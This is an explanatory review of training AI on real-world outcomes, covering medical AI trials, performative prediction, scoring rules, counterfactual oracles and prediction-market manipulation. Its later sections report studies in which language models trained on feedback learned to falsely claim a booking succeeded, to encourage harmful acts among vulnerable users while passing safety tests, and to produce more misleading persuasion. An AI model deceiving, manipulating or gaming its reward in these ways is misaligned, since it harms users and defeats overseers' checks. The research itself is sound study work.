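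*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomized trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. At any one time, each hospital starts vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either a low threshold or one four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial can show whether earlier vasopressin, which the model favoured, reduces deaths, but it does not test the model's advice for individual patients.

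A policy can also look good on average but fail in the cases where doctors most need help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin et al., 2026) tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of death under 12 treatments using data from similar past patients. In the records of 6,928 new patients, the model's recommendations had a significantly higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems.

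Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Without AI advice, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal 47.1 per cent of the time. With a single AI recommendation, this rose to 56.3 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two other ways of presenting the advice did no better. The recommendations themselves were optimal only 31.8 per cent of the time. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring dose, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further from the recommendation.

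Training a medical AI on patient outcomes is complicated when physicians override its recommendations, because a patient's recovery then results from the treatment the physician gave instead. A developer who credited the recovery to the AI's recommendation would reward the model for mistakes that physicians had corrected.

### What language models learn from health records

Language models trained on health records learn from patient outcomes mainly when they are trained to predict them. Most models trained to recommend treatment still learn from clinicians' decisions. *EHR-R1* (2025) used GRPO to train language models on both risk prediction and clinical decision-making, rewarding answers that matched the record. The record contains what happened to the patient, which can be used to score risk predictions, but the recorded answer for a decision is usually what a clinician chose. A model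 therefore gets the highest reward on those decisions by copying clinicians, including their mistakes.

*OncoReason* (2025) also uses GRPO to train a model to predict how long people with cancer will survive. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a language model for liver cancer, trained with separate rewards for survival-related and treatment-related tasks. The developers calculate a separate update for each kind of reward and combine the updates so that one task interferes less with the other. Predicting survival accurately is useful, but it doesn't show which treatment would have helped a patient live longer.

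*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rewards of this kind as immune to reward hacking because a fixed rule compares the answer with the record. Persuasive wording can't raise the score under such a rule, but a model can still score well for the wrong reason. For example, if a record shows that staff called in the palliative-care team, the model can predict death from that decision and learn little about the disease.

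None of these systems rewards a language model for what happened to patients after it advised on their care. The sepsis system of Pei and colleagues does not either, because only the separate model that chooses among treatments learns from outcomes.

*medR* (2026) also argues against using survival as the reward, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very ill one may die despite the best care. A model can learn "superstitious" lessons from either case. Its developers instead reward signs that a patient is stabilizing and use mortality only to check whether that reward produces good policies. This gives the model more feedback at each step, but the result depends on choosing signs that lead to survival.

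### Two studies in Kenya

The best evidence about whether a language model's advice changes patients' outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if there is no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge. Penda adapted the tool by rewriting its instructions and did not train the model on patients' outcomes.

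Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians then judged the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
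| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% | not significant (p = 0.234) |

The reductions in errors were statistically significant. However, the physicians judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. The patients' reports are even weaker evidence because about 60 per cent of the outcome data were missing. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

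The benefit also depended on whether clinicians paid attention. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4 per cent, and clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning at the end fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent, and the reduction in errors grew. A developer who had used the first month's outcomes as a reward would have blamed the model's advice for failures that occurred because clinicians didn't follow it.

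Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later made a larger effort to measure outcomes at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, which they reported in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, so very few outcomes were missing. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Two physicians who did not know which group the patient was in reviewed each possible failure.

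Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the result's direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but leaves the size and even the direction of a small effect uncertain.

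As in the first study, experts rated the written diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. The trial would have provided a clear signal for training a model on those ratings, but almost none for training one on treatment failure.

### How many patients does one comparison take?

Suppose a share *p*₁ of patients have a bad outcome without the AI and *p*₂ with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

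*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent, which gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in all. They multiplied the number by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, and allowed for losing contact with 10 per cent of patients. These steps raise the total to about 7,700, and the trial aimed for 9,000. The table applies the same assumptions to other effects.

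| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment error, as judged by physicians | 57% | 49% | 2,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so comparing just two versions of the tool would take every visit for more than seven months if the goal were to detect a reduction in failures from 2 to 1.8 per cent. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

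Training doesn't require a statistically significant result before each update, but rare outcomes still provide little information. If 2 per cent of treatments fail, each result provides an average of only 0.14 bits, because most results are the expected "no failure". The 9,347 results that Agweyu and colleagues analysed therefore contain at most about 1,300 bits, or roughly as much as 26 words of text. Outcomes are more practical as a reward when bad results are common, as in intensive care, or when each patient provides many measurements, as in diabetes.

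### Measurements that improve while patients do not

A surrogate that changes sooner or more often could reduce these numbers, but many treatments in medicine have improved a surrogate without helping patients. In the late 1980s, doctors gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. A model rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would therefore have learned to prescribe them. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

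Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival for this reason. They cite a trial from 2000 of breathing support for people with severe lung injury. Patients given larger breaths had better oxygen levels in the first few days, but about 40 per cent of them died, compared with 31 per cent of those given smaller breaths. They also cite trials of treatments that raised blood pressure or urine output, but this evidence is weaker. They acknowledge that trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality.

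Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading training signal. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have expected medicine and felt satisfied when they got it. Rewarding a model when patients don't go elsewhere could therefore teach it to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

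Cost is another convenient measure, because insurers record it for everyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm scored patients by predicting their future medical costs. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

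If the algorithm had selected equally ill patients regardless of race, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those who qualified instead of 17.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, the disparity fell by 84 per cent. More data on costs would not have helped, because the algorithm already predicted costs well and cost was the wrong target.

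### A prognosis that comes true

Even survival can be a misleading label if the model's forecast affects who receives treatment. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. With treatment, 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B survive. A model is trained on records from when everyone received treatment, and it predicts both rates correctly. The hospital then decides to treat only patients with at least a 50 per cent chance of survival, so group B goes untreated and only 5 per cent of its patients survive.

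| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors in group B | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that a survivor had a higher forecast than a patient who died (ties count half) | 65% | 81% |

The new rule causes 25 deaths, yet the model appears better at distinguishing patients who will survive from those who will die. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, it will forecast 5 per cent survival for group B, and withholding treatment will seem even more justified. That forecast is accurate under the new rule, but it does not estimate how group B would do with treatment.

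*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that this can happen. It also shows that checking calibration does not solve the problem. In the example, group B's survival falls well below the forecast, which reveals that something has changed, but the hospital might conclude that the model was too optimistic. A model that is perfectly calibrated before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, so it has not helped with treatment decisions. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patient outcomes with and without it, as the trial in Kenya did.

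### Updating a medical model after approval

A model that keeps learning from patients also changes after regulators have reviewed it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the developer of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the developer intends to make
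- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing each new version and releasing it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can release new versions that follow it without applying again. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the developer can't use the plan to release a version that fails the agreed tests. A developer could therefore retrain a model on new outcomes every few months, as long as the model changes only in ways the plan specifies. If the agreed tests only measure how well the model predicts outcomes in recent records, a harmful self-fulfilling model like the one in the example could pass them.

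The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the developer specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment. If a high-risk system keeps learning, the Act also requires its developer to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later uses.

These rules apply only to software that a regulator counts as a medical device. American law exempts some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial went ahead with approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission.

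## When does a forecaster gain by changing what it forecasts?

A hospital that stops treating patients with a poor prognosis can make the prognosis come true. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of the predicted event. A forecast of inflation can likewise make inflation more likely, because people who expect prices to rise may buy early and push prices up. Proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest forecasts in such cases, because a forecaster can improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

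### How exaggeration can pay

Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the probability *p* that a new games console will sell out in its first week. Shoppers who expect a shortage buy early, so the forecast affects the result, and the actual probability is

*q* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.3*p* − 0.4*p*². Lower is better.

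| Published forecast | Actual chance of selling out | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.250 |
| 0.667 | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 0.184 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.100 |

Two thirds is the only self-consistent forecast, the only one that equals the event's probability after publication. But a forecast of 1 scores better, with less than half the expected score, because it makes the event much more predictable even though it overstates the probability by 10 points. Even a forecast of 0, which is wrong by 20 points, scores better than two thirds. The log score penalizes false certainty more severely, but the best forecast under it is still about 0.96 rather than two thirds, which gives the event a probability of 87 per cent.

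A forecaster can also gain from a small exaggeration. If it adds 0.01 to the self-consistent forecast, the inaccuracy alone worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, because the penalty is the square of the error. The higher forecast also raises the event's probability by 0.7 percentage points, which improves the expected score by about 0.0025.

### Fines for misreporting

Chan (2022) proves in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that no strictly proper scoring rule prevents this when an event's probability moves towards the forecast, as in the example. For any true probability between 0 and 1 other than 0.5, the forecaster gains by misreporting slightly.

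Chan then adds audits, which the forecaster is more likely to fail the further its forecast is from the true probability. Suppose the chance of failing is the square of that distance. With a fine of 1, equal to the full range of the Brier score, the forecaster's best choice in the example falls from 1 to 0.86. A fine of 2 lowers it to 0.74, and a fine of 10 to 0.68. No fine lowers it to the true probability of two thirds, because as the forecast approaches that value, the chance of failing an audit shrinks faster than the gain from exaggerating.

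Chan proposes paying the forecaster the same amount whatever happens, while keeping the audits and the fine. Only the fine then depends on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by being honest. But this assumes that audits can detect how far a forecast is from the true probability, and a developer who could measure that would have little need for the forecast. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

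Honesty is also hard to define when a forecast can change the outcome. Chan models elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In this model, if a candidate has a 90 per cent chance of winning before anyone publishes a forecast, the honest forecast is 90 per cent, but publishing it lowers the chance to about 64 per cent.

### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

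In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) instead count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent. They assume the forecaster knows how its report will affect the event, but the person choosing the scoring rule does not. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

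They also limit how inaccurate that forecast can be. The forecaster's influence is the largest change in the event's probability per unit of change in the forecast, which is 0.7 in the example. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error is at most half the influence. Even an influence of 0.2 can distort the forecast. If the self-consistent forecast is 0.875, the best report is 1, although the event's probability is then only 0.9. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects, the best forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities.

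For yes-or-no events, a developer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a suitable scoring rule, provided the influence has a known limit. Such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. In the console example, an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use must penalize a small misreport about ten times as heavily near two thirds as near one half to keep the error to five percentage points. Keeping it to one point raises the ratio to more than 100,000. A model trained this way might learn very little about events with a probability near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

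Changing the training objective works better. The developer can hold the event's probability fixed while improving the forecast, publish the new forecast, see how the event's probability changes, and repeat. In the example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 finds that the event has a 55 per cent chance, so it moves to 0.55. The chance then becomes 58.5 per cent, and after ten rounds the forecast is 0.662. It approaches two thirds because no step rewards the forecaster for changing the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some forms of gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's weights, also lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Prediction markets produce nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little weight.

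Several forecasts can be self-consistent but have very different consequences. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. Under their formula, repeated updating from 55 per cent leads to 10 per cent, while starting from 65 per cent leads to 90. Both final forecasts are honest and have the same expected Brier score, but the forecast of 90 per cent probably ruins the bank.

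### Competition between forecasters

If a decision-maker asks for a separate forecast for each possible action, the forecaster can no longer influence the result by prompting an action whose consequences it hasn't forecast. But it can still lie to steer the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which action A has a 50 per cent chance of success and action B a 25 per cent chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. A forecaster that claims A has only a 20 per cent chance gets the decision-maker to choose B instead. Its forecast for B is honest and more confident, so its expected score rises to −0.56.

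Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If an action leads to a more predictable result, everyone's score rises and the gain cancels out. Suppose the first forecaster lies about action A, a second is honest, and the decision-maker relies on the more optimistic forecast for each action. The decision-maker then chooses A. The liar's expected log score is −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar gets −0.22 after subtraction. Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can guarantee that the decision-maker picks the best action and gets an honest forecast for it.

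The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one has better information than the others, its forecasts could differ from theirs for good reasons, and Hudson leaves the theory of that case to future work. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to include the choices a forecast could influence. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, and not what to order, a forecast that the meal will disappoint could lead the professor to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true.

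Hudson tested the method on small neural networks with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training rewarded the networks for their effect on the decision. They became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts and the decisions kept improving.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees

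Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the influence itself. An oracle, in this context, is an AI that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its forecast before anyone knows whether people will see it.
2. With some small probability, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
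3. Otherwise, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.

Because the oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read it. If people read a forecast of an accident and prevent the accident, the forecast was useful as a warning even though it didn't match what happened.

For other purposes, a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it can be misleading. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 with the forecast hidden, the network correctly forecast 6 for that case, but the company made 7.8 when people saw the forecast. The only public forecast that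 would have come true for that company was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

The method also produces training data slowly. If a system answered 500 questions a day and hid 1 per cent of the answers, it would get five usable outcomes a day. Collecting 5,120, the number Turtel and colleagues used, would take almost three years. Hiding 10 per cent would cut this to about 100 days, but people would lose one forecast in ten, perhaps including one they urgently needed. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must also give the treatment without having seen the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the result depends on how well that model represents a world in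 which people don't read the answers.

Other forecasters can undo the protection. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the method as ordinary training on a random sample of live questions. A commenter on the post imagines several groups each building an oracle for the stock market. When one group hides its forecast, the others may still publish theirs, so each oracle can learn from outcomes that similar oracles have influenced.

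### When does training reward influence?

In an archive, the outcome has already happened and no forecast can change it. If the console sold out last year, forecasts of 0.7 and 1 are scored against the same fact. The model therefore can't improve its score by influencing the outcome, and an honest forecast gives the best expected score. The same is true of live training when the events don't respond to forecasts, such as the temperature in Dallas, or when nobody outside the system sees the forecasts.

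Whether live training with published forecasts rewards influence depends on how the developer calculates the reward. Suppose a model samples three forecasts of 2/3 and one forecast of 1 for the console, and the developer publishes one at random and scores all four against the same outcome. If the forecast of 1 is public, its expected Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.144 for the others. If another forecast is public, the forecast of 1 scores 0.333 and the others 0.222. On average, the exaggerated forecast does 0.054 worse than the group, so GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would discourage it. The shared outcome cancels much of the benefit of influence, in a similar way to Hudson's zero-sum scoring.

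That protection disappears if the developer samples and publishes one forecast per question and compares its score with a baseline that doesn't depend on the outcome. A forecast of 1 then gets the full improvement of 0.122 over a forecast of two thirds. Choosing between models can have the same effect. If a company publishes forecasts from several versions and keeps the one with the best live score, it may select the version that influences events most, even if each version was trained only on archives. Hudson lists such selection, including competition between companies, as one way performative prediction could arise.

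### Could a model learn influence from an archive?

Another of Hudson's routes requires no reward for influence. Two models trained on past events could choose their forecasts differently. One reports the probability it estimates, and the other considers possible reports and chooses the one with the best expected score. On past events they give identical answers, because the honest report has the best expected score. Once people start acting on the forecasts, the first model still reports its estimate, while the second would report 1 for the console if it could predict how shoppers would react. The developer cannot tell from training on past events which model it has produced.

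The main argument against this worry is that training on past events gives a model no reason to develop the second strategy, because working out how readers will react takes extra effort and never improves the score. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, commenters agree that common training algorithms reward performance only within the current episode, but they disagree about what kind of model this produces. One argues that a model that also cares about later episodes might be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai replies that gradient descent would probably keep adjusting such a model until it cared only about the current episode.

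The experimental evidence is limited. Hudson took networks that had already learned to influence decisions and trained them without any reward for doing so, which is similar to training on historical data. Their influence declined, though less than under one form of zero-sum training. Hudson also reports that training networks on historical data first made no major difference to the results, so in this setting it did not prevent them from learning to influence decisions later. But all these networks learned to do so because the training rewarded it directly, so the experiments don't test whether a model trained only on historical data would start influencing decisions on its own. One way to test a language model would be to tell it the formula for the console and see whether it answers two thirds or 1.

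### People who changed the outcome to win a bet

People already respond to this kind of incentive. In February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that large Bitcoin orders then began arriving on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds before each contract closed. The resulting price movements partly reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests the orders did not reflect new information.

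The researchers classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with a 90 to 100 per cent chance of winning shortly before the close normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time in periods classified as manipulated when the late orders went against it. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, which together made $8.2 million in those periods. They inferred this from profits, without direct evidence of intent, so some of the accounts may have been lucky. Hedging is a less likely explanation, because traders have little to hedge when a bet is almost decided.

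Other bettors seem to have tried to change the record of an event instead of the event. On 15 April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, which Polymarket used to settle bets, rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), one trader made more than $21,000 that day by betting that the high would not be 18°C. The French weather service filed a police complaint about suspected tampering. NPR (2026) reports that the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, but the evidence doesn't establish who, if anyone, interfered with the sensor.

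A month earlier, bettors had threatened to kill Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, unless he changed a report about where an Iranian missile had landed, as he describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*. He kept the report as it was, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*. If he had changed it, an automated resolver that relies on news reports would have recorded the false correction as the outcome, and a developer training on that question would have rewarded the wrong forecasts.

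These bettors used trades and threats, whereas a forecaster in the console example only needs to publish a number. Market prices may also sometimes influence outcomes just by being published. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites research in which prominent signals such as polls influenced real political outcomes, and argues that a similar effect from market prices is hard to rule out.

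Changing how a contract settles can remove much of the incentive to manipulate its outcome. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the Bitcoin contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds instead of the price at a single moment, so moving the price for only the last ten seconds had one sixth of the effect. Dai and colleagues found that late orders against the favourite no longer changed the result more often than in normal periods. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts they identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, and in the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway because the researchers had chosen the accounts for their high profits, but that would not explain why late orders stopped changing the result unusually often.

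## What do models learn when they can change the outcome they are rewarded for?

A forecaster should not influence the event it predicts, but advisers and agents are useful only if they change what happens. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and avoids the predicted crash, as the developers intended. But a reward based on outcomes reinforces any influence that improves the result, including kinds the user would object to.

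### One reward, several ways to earn it

Suppose an AI fitness coach has 100 clients who each want to run 10 km in an hour after 12 weeks of training. Its reward is the share of clients who meet that goal. Half the clients already run regularly and have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, and the other half are beginners with a 10 per cent chance, so 40 would normally succeed. The coach could raise the share to 60 per cent in several ways.

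| What the coach does | Clients who meet their goal | Clients who can run 10 km in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gives ordinary training plans | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 |
| Gives better training plans | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 |
| Persuades clients to aim for 70 minutes | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 |
| Turns away 40 beginners | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 |
| Recommends an app that overstates distances | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 |
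| Has clients book every evening slot at the local track | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60, but other runners can't train |

A model can earn reward by making better plans, which is the intended method, or by changing the client's goal, selecting easy cases, altering the measurement or harming third parties. All five methods earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever ones the model tries.

The action alone doesn't always show whether influence is unwanted. Persuading an injured client to aim for a slower time, for example, may be good coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and reasons that a person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. A coach could get a client to accept an easier goal by explaining the risk of further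 injury, which is persuasion, or by making a healthy client feel hopeless, which is manipulation. The reward is the same in both cases if the client then meets the goal.

### Models that make their own task easier

Krueger and colleagues studied models that can change their own future inputs. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next one by a full point. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and with an ordinary training method it almost never did.

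They then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents then learned to cooperate, because copies that had made their own next step easier scored better and so were more likely to be copied. Another algorithm, Q-learning, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without this selection. Its agents usually repeated their last choice, so an agent that cooperated had usually cooperated the step before as well. The algorithm attributed the benefit of that earlier cooperation to the current choice.

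Cooperation is harmless in this test, but the same selection had worse effects in a simulated news service, where a recommender predicted which articles readers would click. The simulated readers grew more interested in the topics they saw, and those who liked their recommendations visited more often. Selection among 20 copies made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type. Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify such changes but doesn't show that real readers react this way.

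They also tried moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that another copy would benefit from its influence. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work for the news recommender.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Language models can learn to treat users differently depending on how they give feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea.

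In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, all of them approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to encourage them. The researchers then reduced the share of users who approved to 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified them from background information about their character, such as signs that they were gullible, and could also identify them when the background gave a different clue.

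This kind of targeting is hard to detect with average scores, because at least 98 per cent of conversations can look normal. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

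Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad advice. Their experiments show what training does when such users exist but don't measure how common they are. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that some real users reward flattery.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, each with 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions. Each model then learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred and to predict their comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

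The table compares each trained model with its original version on new items. GPT-4o judged whether a text misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
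| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the false details were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths instead of at least 78.

The evidence is more mixed than El and Zou's conclusion that competition consistently erodes alignment. The largest increase they report, 188.6 per cent, is a rise in disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of one model's posts, while the other model's disinformation fell. Their abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. They also compare the trained models with the original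 model, not with one trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the change may come from the additional training itself.

The only test with real people used Llama's sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and the test did not examine whether false claims explained their preference.

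### Does manipulation work on real people?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. About a third of participants read cards that argued for one side, and the rest discussed the topic with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by donating part of their bonus to a campaign. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, and the researchers explained this at the end.

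When the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques, 30.3 per cent of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8 per cent without those instructions. But in most comparisons across policy, investment and health, the model was about equally persuasive with and without the instructions. Both versions generally changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investment. The model was least effective on health, where the version without the instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries.

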